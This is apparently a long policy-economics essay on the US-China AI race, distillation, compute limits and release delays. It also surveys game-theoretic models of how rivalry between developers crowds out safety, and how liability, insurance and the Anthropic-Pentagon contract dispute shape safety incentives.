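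Distillation can work very well. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has learned from an American model, others can learn from that developer's model.

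ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A follower can buy specialised training data for much less than the leader paid a few months earlier, and copy methods the leader has shown to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how several other developers soon produced reasoning models after OpenAI released the first one. ChinaTalk estimates that China is now six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not draft in these ways.

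This changes the dilemma described at the start, because the rival's speed depends partly on the side that is waiting. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, the rival moves at full speed while the other side waits.

### Limits on computing power

One way to slow AI development is to limit the resources developers can use for training, for example by capping their computing power. Capability falls proportionally less than computing power, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing as the last. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead and every doubling contributes equally, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months.

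The table applies this rule to larger cuts. In one of the last two columns, copying always closes half of the gap, and in the other it closes up to 6.5 months of it.

| American computing power compared with China's | Lead without copying | Lead if copying closes half | Lead if copying closes up to 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
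| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | none |

ChinaTalk concludes that under limits of this kind the United States would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. The table supports that conclusion for a cut of one half. For a cut of three quarters, whether it holds depends on how copying works, which can't be determined from a single estimate of 6.5 months. Copying probably helps less as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to learn, and this supports the more optimistic column.

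The table also assumes that American computing power keeps growing as fast as China's after the cut. Under a fixed cap, the United States would lose about another three months every time China doubled its computing power.

### Release delays

The other option is to let developers keep building models but make them test each one longer before release. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it at once. A Chinese developer matches it seven months later, in August. Without a released model to copy, the Chinese developer would have needed about 13 months, until the following February.

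If the American developer holds the model back until July, the Chinese developer can't copy it before then, so it catches up between August and February, probably well after August. The American lead in finished models is then at least as long as before. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the lead and possibly widen it.

That lead would be shorter for customers, who would get the American model in July and a Chinese equivalent at most seven months later. The American developer would also lose six months of sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of this money would go to Chinese companies, since customers could keep using older American models.

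A release delay gives testers time to find ways criminals could misuse a model, but it does not prevent accidents at the developer, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Limits on computing power address that danger more directly, but they reduce a competitive lead more than a delay does.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

ChinaTalk's conclusion, that the United States could regulate by itself without losing its lead, depends on several things that may turn out otherwise.

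- Chinese developers must really depend on American models. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, which shows that they find them useful. It does not show how much slower they would be without them. Moonshot, one of the developers Anthropic accused, says its Kimi K3 model improved because of a new design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

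- Copying must remain possible. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways round. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind, but its speed will no longer depend on American releases. A month of slower training would then cost the United States roughly a month of its lead, although it would have more months to spend.

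- The United States must keep its advantage in chips. A rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts the overseas data centres from which Chinese companies rent computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they supply about a fifth of China's total, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. The six months in the title depend on the Commerce Department enforcing the rule, which is far from certain.

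- Computing power must keep buying capability at about the same rate. If LLMs start to do most AI research themselves, a developer that slows down for six months may fall behind by more than six months' worth of today's progress.

- Secrets must stay secret. A model that a developer holds back for half a year is also a model that spies have half a year longer to steal before its release.

Some early evidence on chips comes from anonymous forecasts made within weeks of the rule. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, but a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it into 2027. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Companies with large stockpiles of American chips,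 such as Alibaba and Tencent, will feel the effects less than small ones, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can replace American ones.

### The argument that any pause hands over the lead

Sacks argued against slowing down, saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". ChinaTalk estimates a similar gap but draws a different conclusion from it.

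There are good reasons to be wary of giving up any of the lead. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows what they have not released, and although the gap has averaged seven months, it was only four for a period. China may also do more with weaker models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post that favours safety rules, accepts that China is strong in manufacturing and could put less advanced AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. If so, the United States may be clearly ahead only in frontier models. And if the first country to automate AI research pulls away for good, losing the lead would be permanent.

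Amodei partly agrees. In his essay on pacing, which Qian quotes, he wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". A long pause by the United States alone would very likely lead to the outcome Sacks fears.

A pause would not necessarily erase the American lead over China. If American developers stopped for three months and China did not slow down at all, a seven-month lead would shrink to four months. Most safety rules delay developers far less than that. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. By that estimate, a rule that used up 1% of a developer's computing power would delay it by two or three days.

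Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If a small lead is too valuable to give up and a large one is an achievement to protect, no lead will ever be large enough to justify slowing down.

She also thinks that people exaggerate China's strengths. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn that electricity into computing power. The best-known researchers who have returned to China are exceptions. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

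### Whether there is a race at all

Other critics object to the word "race". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2025 that talk of a race between the United States and China for decisive dominance through AI is misleading. He also argued that it is dangerous, because it discourages cooperation and makes caution look like surrender. If each government believes the other is racing, both may skip precautions in order to win, even if neither had planned to race.

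Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on later work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of an AI race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, cited the threat of Chinese dominance in an essay against AI safety regulation. Companies that want fewer rules and more data centres have an obvious interest in promoting this idea, which is a reason to check their claims carefully but does not make them false.

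The United States and China seem to want different things from AI, which is the better evidence against a simple race. China's official targets are about adoption, and Astral Codex Ten doubts that its leaders much believe in superintelligence. If they are content to stay a year behind at the frontier while putting AI into factories, an American slowdown helps them less than Sacks supposes. But intentions can change, and outsiders judge them poorly. Chinese developers compete hard at the frontier whatever their government's priorities, and both countries' militaries can use what the developers build.

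Calls for restraint can also sound like part of the contest. Amodei combined his with a demand for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the state-run *Global Times* that the American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Russian state media repeated his remarks in Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). The suspicion is easy to understand, though both outlets have their own reasons to voice it. The chip controls give the United States more room to slow down by itself, but they also give China a reason to doubt that safety is the purpose.

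## How rivalry between developers draws effort away from safety

Economists would not be surprised if Ma were right about the American developers. A developer that slows down falls behind its rivals, while the safety it adds protects them as well as itself. Several researchers have tried to work out how much care developers will take under this pressure. Most conclude that it will be too little, though in some conditions rivalry makes developers wait too long.

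### A race between teams

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a level of care from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. Only the winner's care affects the chance of disaster. If the winner's level of care is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

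A team's willingness to take risks depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, so it has no reason to take risks with safety. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. A firm can have low enmity without feeling goodwill towards its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same idea, points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first is not worth much, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy.

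Suppose the teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader takes care $s$, the second team can win only by taking less care than $s - \Delta$. A safe win is worth 1 to it and a rival's safe win is worth $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. It will therefore undercut the leader if $s - \Delta$ is more than $(1-e)s$. The most care the leader can take without provoking this is

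$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or complete care if $\Delta$ is at least as large as $e$. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can take care of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%. At 0.2 or below, the leader can take complete care.

With more teams, the runner-up is more likely to be close behind the leader. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, enmity is 1 and the leader takes as much care as it can, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, so that skill matters more relative to care, the chances drop to 23% and 45%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capability, since teams that discover they are almost equally capable have the strongest reason to take less care.

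None of these percentages is a forecast. They depend on a single race with one prize, in which every bit of care costs speed.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of getting there first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom" but slows the firm down. When more firms share the industry's resources, they spend more of the total on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect winning to leave them worse off than if nobody had built AGI.

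A simpler model than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose $n$ developers each spend a share $x$ of their budget on speed and the rest on safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed. If the winner spent a share $x$ on speed, the chance of a disaster is $q = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the others get 0. If there is a disaster, every developer gets $-2$, whoever caused it.

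Spending a little more on speed makes a developer more likely to win but makes its victory more dangerous. Once each developer has struck the best balance given what the others do, the chance of disaster is

$$q = \frac{n-1}{2.5n-1},$$

and the expected value of winning is $(1-q) - 2q$, or $1 - 3q$.

| Developers | Share of budget spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
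| 2 | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 44% | 33% | 0 |
| 6 | 51% | 36% | −0.07 |
| 10 | 56% | 38% | −0.13 |

With six developers, winning has an expected value of −0.07, but a rival's victory is worse, at −0.71, because the loser faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. So each developer prefers to race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The critical number of four depends on the values chosen here.

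*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gets a similar result from a model of when to invest. Under conditions it calls the "suicide region", firms deploy as fast as possible despite expecting to lose money.

This could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn that the technology may be catastrophic while spending billions on it. They may also be sincere when they ask for rules that bind everyone, since these would let each company take more care without falling behind. But an executive who thought the danger was small and wanted to look responsible might act in much the same way, so this behaviour is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it.

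In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only two or three developers. Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, though having fewer competitors would probably raise prices for adopters.

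### Whether more rivals always mean more danger

Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) supposes that a dangerous activity threatens everyone once it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity can last. If AI development works like this, reducing the number of developers from five to two would make it more dangerous.

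Nobody has shown which of the two models is closer to the real industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, which better describes a developer's everyday choices. But Polborn's assumption of an unknown threshold is also reasonable, because nobody knows much about when a model becomes too dangerous.

Researchers disagree about whether one developer's restraint leads others to hold back. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that rivals only partly match the slowdown, and that with a different prize they might not slow down at all. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms both pause if they are only a little beyond what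 is safe, but race if they are far beyond it.

### How much of the rush comes from the prize

Gan tries to separate two reasons that developers race. Each wants to be first, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. A government might do most by reducing the value of being first if that prize matters more, or by making developers pay for the harm they cause if the shared danger does.

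The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them as a scenario, not as estimates.

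Slowing down helps because it gives researchers more time to learn about safety, and what they learn protects every later model. Putting more resources into safety without slowing down helps much less. If every developer had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

Gan measures how much the prize contributes by removing the contest for first place and leaving everything else unchanged. This closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The share depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first, and the average over both orders is 65%. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25%, they fall to 69% and 44%.

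These results partly reflect how Gan set up the model. He assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that choice. At this pace, another month of delay would lower the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and disregard for rivals' losses would lead a developer to refuse that delay only if it saved less than 0.75 points. Gan attributes the rest of the developers' unwillingness to wait to the prize. If real developers hurry because they think the danger is small, he would be wrongly attributing the effect of their optimism to the prize.

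One odd implication is that publishing everything could slow the race. If every developer shared its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance everyone's models, so each would bear all the danger its research added. Each would then choose the slower pace they would agree on together. Gan accepts that this is an ideal case, since real developers publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

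### Releasing early or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when developers release a finished model, using a setting with two firms and two periods. Each firm can release its product in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. A product is unsafe with probability $\lambda$. Releasing it reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage.

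A firm earns 1 for supplying the whole market with a safe product for one period, and the maker of an unsafe product loses $L$. Two firms that release at the same time split the market equally. But if one firm releases a safe product in the first period and its rival follows in the second, the early firm keeps more than half of the market, a share $k$. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for such an advantage: users supply data that improves the product, a better model helps its developer build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch.

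The two products may share the same flaws, because developers use similar methods. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if the risks are independent, and 1 if the products are always both safe or both unsafe. The chance that both are safe is

$$\mu = (1-\lambda)^2 + \rho\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

Suppose first that testing always reveals whether a product is safe. A firm then learns nothing from releasing early that it could not learn by testing. Suppose also that the chance of an unsafe product is 55%, $L$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 0.5. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to lose $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.10$ in that period, so two firms maximising their joint profit would both test first.

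The reward for releasing first comes in the second period, if both products turn out to be safe. If both periods count equally, it is worth $\mu(k - \tfrac{1}{2})$. With $\mu$ at about 0.33, the reward is 0.13 when the early firm keeps 90% of the market. This exceeds the expected loss of 0.10, so a firm does better to release early. The table gives one firm's expected profit over both periods, first when the early firm keeps 90% of the market and then when it keeps 70%.

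| | Early firm keeps 90% | Early firm keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| It releases early and the rival tests | 0.317 | 0.252 |
| It tests and the rival releases early | 0.156 | 0.222 |
| Both release early | 0.237 | 0.237 |

With 90%, this is a true prisoner's dilemma, and Choi and colleagues call the outcome a race to the bottom.

With 70%, the firms are in an assurance game. Choi and colleagues attribute any early release by both firms in this game to fear of missing out. The fear has a rational basis, because when both firms release early, they split the market and each bears only half of the expected loss.

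Similar technology makes a race more likely because it correlates the firms' risks. A firm with a safe product is then more likely to face a rival with a safe product, so a head start is worth more. If the risks were independent in the 90% example, the reward for being first would fall from 0.13 to 0.08, below the expected loss of 0.10, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

### When firms wait for a rival to go first

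Competition can also make firms too slow. If private tests miss some problems, the first release gives the rival useful information at no cost.

Suppose the two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance that they are unsafe, and each firm's test catches three quarters of unsafe products. A firm that releases early keeps 60% of the market. If both firms test first, each expects a profit of 0.069. If one releases early, it expects 0.040, while its rival expects 0.160 because the rival can see whether the product is safe before following. Their combined profit would be 0.200 if one went first, compared with 0.138 if both tested. But the firm that went first would earn less than if both tested, so both test first.

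The hospitals in the triage example had the same reason to wait. For the two developers, waiting too long is inefficient only because it lowers their combined profit. If an accident would seriously harm the public, the extra caution may be good.

Choi and colleagues find three regimes when $L$ is 1 and both periods count equally. If the chance of an unsafe product is between 50% and about 67%, a race to the bottom can occur if the first-mover advantage is large enough. At a 55% risk, the early firm must keep more than about 61% of the market, and at a 60% risk, more than 75%. If the advantage is smaller, or the risk is between 67% and about 73%, the possible problem is too little early entry. Whether either problem occurs also depends on the quality of the tests and the correlation between the products. Above 73%, both firms hold back, which also maximises their joint profit, so competition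 causes no distortion. These boundaries assume that firms in an assurance game choose the better outcome. If fear of missing out can lead them to the worse one, races to the bottom occur under more conditions.

If the risk is below 50%, firms release early even when they act together, because the release is profitable from the start. The boundary is 50% because an accident costs little in the example. In general, it is $1/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the cost of an accident divided by what the firm could earn in a period. If an accident costs nine times those earnings, the boundary is 10%, so the theory also applies to products with a much lower risk of an accident.

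Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to frontier AI. It assumes that an unsafe product does damage for only one period, which fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice better than a publicly downloadable AI model that can't be withdrawn. It also assumes a first-mover advantage, the size of which is uncertain. Businesses have been switching between OpenAI and Anthropic quickly enough to change which company is larger, so an early release may not keep customers for long.

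### An experiment with safe and unsafe choices

In these models, firms calculate their best choice perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people choose. They paired participants recruited online as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half and earned it more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it.

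The player in front at the end won 100 points, compared with at most 2.4 for a single round. But winners could lose all their points from the game. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. They had expected fewer Unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They had also expected people who were more willing to take risks in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often, but found no such link.

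The rules may explain the first result, because they rewarded a little risk well even in the 90% group. In a nine-round race against somebody who always chose Safe, a player could win the 100 points by choosing Unsafe just once, at a 10% risk of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the analyses behind the main findings after seeing these results, so those findings are more tentative. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe.

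The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This effect was barely significant, and only with a control for the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

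Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Every participant had a rival, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the risk-taking came from competition. When a risk went wrong, only the player who had taken it lost points, so the experiment tested how people compete for a prize but not how they treat harm to others. Its most useful result is that people tended to match their rivals, which is how players behave in an assurance game.

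### Evidence from real developers

The evidence on developers themselves is mostly indirect. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, warns that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risks. Choi and colleagues, drawing on the 2025 edition, likewise write that competition can lead companies to spend less time and money on risks. Both describe a plausible pressure, but neither measures how much safety work a developer drops when a rival gets closer.

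To measure how much rivalry draws effort away from safety, researchers would need to know how long each developer tested its models, how many people and how much computing power it assigned to safety, and how these changed when a rival released a better model. Developers keep most of this private. Even a falling share of spending on safety would be hard to interpret, because a company that doubles its safety budget while tripling everything else is doing more safety work than before.

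### The assumptions that make the models pessimistic

Most of the pessimistic results depend on the winner taking nearly all of the reward. In the invented example with four developers, if each loser received half as much as the winner whenever no disaster occurred, the developers would cut their spending on speed from 44% of their budgets to 16%, and the chance of disaster would fall from 33% to 20%.

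The market for LLMs so far looks more like the second case. Several developers earn large revenues at once, and Chinese developers have followed the American leaders within months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what the winner of a race would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. But developers act on what they expect, so if they believe that the first AI able to improve itself will leave every competitor behind, they may race as if there were only one prize, even if that belief is wrong.

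The models also assume that much of the harm falls on others. If, in the example, the developer that caused a disaster had to compensate the other three, it would bear the whole loss of 8 instead of its own 2, and the chance of disaster would fall from 33% to about 7%. Counting harm to the public would further widen the gap between what is good for the developers and what is good for everyone. Compensation can work this way only if the developer survives and can afford to pay, so it is a much better remedy for a costly accident than for a catastrophe.

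Rivalry can draw effort away from safety even when resources are not fixed, because testing takes time. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, speed and safety compete for the same budget, so a developer that wants to go faster has to take resources from safety. A rich developer can hire more safety researchers without dismissing anyone else, and some safety work also improves the product, since customers want a model that does what they ask. But hiring more testers does not shorten a three-month trial with real users. The firms studied by Choi and colleagues have no budget to divide, and they can still end up in a race to the bottom, because releasing early means skipping the test.

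## When customers and liability make safety pay

A customer who suffers from a model's mistakes will pay for a model that makes fewer of them. If a travel agency's chatbot invents a refund rule, the agency may have to honour it and may lose the traveller's business. Preventing such errors saves the agency money, so competition for customers like it can make developers more careful. In most models of an AI race, by contrast, care mainly slows a developer down.

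### Safety training as a way to save money

Tsoy, whose version of the Cournot game appeared earlier, models a market of this kind. One developer supplies an LLM to several competing adopters. The LLM lowers their production costs, but its errors cost them money through fines or a damaged reputation. Safety training, which here means collecting examples of good behaviour and training the model on them, makes errors rarer. An adopter's cost per unit of output is

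$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the amount of safety training. The cost would fall to $a$ if the model were perfectly trained, $b$ measures how expensive errors are, and $\beta$ measures how quickly training reduces them. The first examples help a lot and later ones help less and less.

In the full model, adopters also choose how much to sell. The choice of $n$ is easier to follow if output is fixed at $q$ and each unit of safety training costs $k$. The adopter then wants the lowest total of error costs and training costs, $qb/n^{\beta} + kn$. It should keep training until one more unit costs as much as it saves, which gives

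$$n^* = \left(\frac{\beta b q}{k}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a travel agency's chatbot handles 50,000 conversations a year. With 1,000 training examples, errors cost the agency an average of 50 cents per conversation, and each example costs €1. The agency's total cost is lowest with 5,000 examples, when errors and training each cost €5,000 a year.

The best amount of training grows with the square root of the number of conversations, so if the agency doubles its conversations, that amount rises by about 41%. Each conversation becomes 29% less likely to go wrong, but there are twice as many, so total errors still rise by 41%.

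The agency counts only its own losses. If errors also cost travellers €1.50 per conversation at the starting level of training, the total harm is four times the agency's own loss. If the agency counted all of that harm, the best amount of training would double to 10,000 examples.

### Why competing adopters train more than suits them jointly

An adopter with fewer errors has lower costs, which hurts its rivals. In the game with the two translation agencies, for every euro that one agency gains from a small cost cut, the other loses 50 cents. If the two decided together, they would subtract that loss, so the cut would be worth half as much to them. Deciding separately, each does about 41% more safety training than would maximise their joint profit, again with $\beta$ equal to 1. With five agencies, the rivals together lose 80 cents for every euro that one agency gains, and each agency does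 more than twice as much training as would maximise their joint profit.

Customers gain from the lower prices, so this extra training is not necessarily wasteful. When two agencies sell the same service, competition produces exactly the amount of training that is best for the agencies and their customers together, but with more than two it produces too much by that measure. Tsoy leaves out the direct harm that errors do to customers, and including it raises the ideal amount if training can prevent most of the errors.

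More competitors do not necessarily make a market safer, because each firm sells less and so saves less by making its model safer. Going from two agencies to five cuts each one's safety training by about a fifth.

### Why the developer may train too little

The developer could do much of this training once for everybody. In the main model, errors cost the developer nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer LLM. It bargains over the fee with each adopter separately and keeps only part of what its training is worth to them.

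The developer can do far less safety training than would maximise everyone's joint profit. Its general examples help less with a particular adopter's task than the adopter's own examples would. Suppose that 10,000 general examples help as much as 100 of the adopter's. If the developer charges a flat subscription and keeps half of the gain, it does only a quarter of the training that would maximise joint profit. The adopters would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but they negotiate separately and do not reach such a deal.

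At first this shortfall wastes money without making products less safe, because adopters that train the model further make up the difference themselves at a higher cost. A small firm that rents a chatbot and has no data of its own can't do this, so it gets whatever safety the developer provides. If none of the adopters can train the model further, the developer may even train it more than would maximize the industry's joint profit, because it can charge each adopter for an edge over the others that disappears once they all have the safer model.

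A government can raise safety by setting a minimum standard. In the model this never reduces safety training, but a very strict standard may lead adopters to give up the LLM or the developer to leave the market.

Tsoy covers only ordinary errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that the LLM does not let one firm drive the others out of business. The results are theoretical predictions, and nobody has yet checked them against what firms spend on safety.

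### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

The law can change how much of the harm a firm has to take into account. *The coverage gap*, aicentral's commentary on AI insurance, describes how Air Canada had to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had made up. The airline, as the adopter, bore the cost, as adopters do in Tsoy's main model.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million because Google's AI-written search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. By its own account, Wolf River lost $25 million of sales in 2024 as customers cancelled. It had not chosen to use the AI, so it could not switch to a better one. An award against Google would give developers a financial reason to prevent errors about people and companies that don't use their products.

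Whether the law holds the developer or the adopter responsible may matter less than one would expect. In an extension of the model, Tsoy moves part of the existing liability from adopters to the developer. Safety and profits stay the same because the developer raises its fees to cover the new risk. But adding liability for harm that nobody paid for before increases safety training if that training can prevent most of the harm. If it can't, the liability mainly makes the LLM less profitable, and everyone may spend less on safety. In practice, who is responsible probably matters more than in the model, since a small adopter may be unable to pay for the damage or judge the risk.

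### What insurers do to the incentive

Insurance can weaken a firm's incentive to be careful. A fully insured firm has little reason to improve its safeguards if its premium doesn't depend on them. If the insurer charges careful firms less, they save money before anything has gone wrong.

Some American insurers are instead declining to cover the risk. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for most of the country's commercial insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By September, thousands of general liability policies included the exclusion (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

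Such an exclusion applies to careful and careless firms alike, but it makes each pay for its own accidents. If insurance had covered three quarters of an adopter's losses at a fixed premium, losing the cover would multiply $b$ by four, and with $\beta = 1$ the adopter would double its safety training.

This works only if the firm knows it has lost its insurance cover. National Law Review warns that owners may think they are renewing the same policy as last year. Rosanes (2026) says in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that policies that do not mention AI could also lead to disputes, and that insurers have no common standard.

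*“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), the law firm Jones Day's guide for policyholders, points out that existing policies may still pay for many AI losses, such as those from discrimination by a hiring tool. Some insurers now ask about AI before they offer cover, which could eventually lower premiums for firms with good safeguards.

Insurers are less suited to pricing faults in the LLMs themselves. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to aicentral. They worry instead about a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once. Insurers normally rely on accidents happening independently, so that premiums from the many firms without a claim pay for the few that have one.

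### Whether buyers choose safer suppliers

Sales don't clearly show whether businesses prefer a safer developer. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* describes Anthropic as long seen as the most safety-focused major developer. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among paying American businesses, but it also makes a popular coding tool, so many of these customers may have chosen it for the product's quality. A better test would compare models that do the same job equally well and differ only in safety.

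Some buyers want fewer limits. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract his department signs permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to accept this without exceptions.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. The company dropped most but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

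Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said that he had many other vendors, none of which would have a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, set out the military's objection for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. The objection is that the military cannot be sure of having a tool that a mission depends on if the vendor keeps control over its lawful uses.

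The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude.

Anthropic did not give in by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February 2026, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

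### What the refusal cost and what it brought in

The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the losses that the company's executives described to the courts in March:

- They expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts.
- A partner switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which ended more than $100 million of expected revenue.
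- One financial-technology customer cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, and another customer paused a $15 million contract.
- More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

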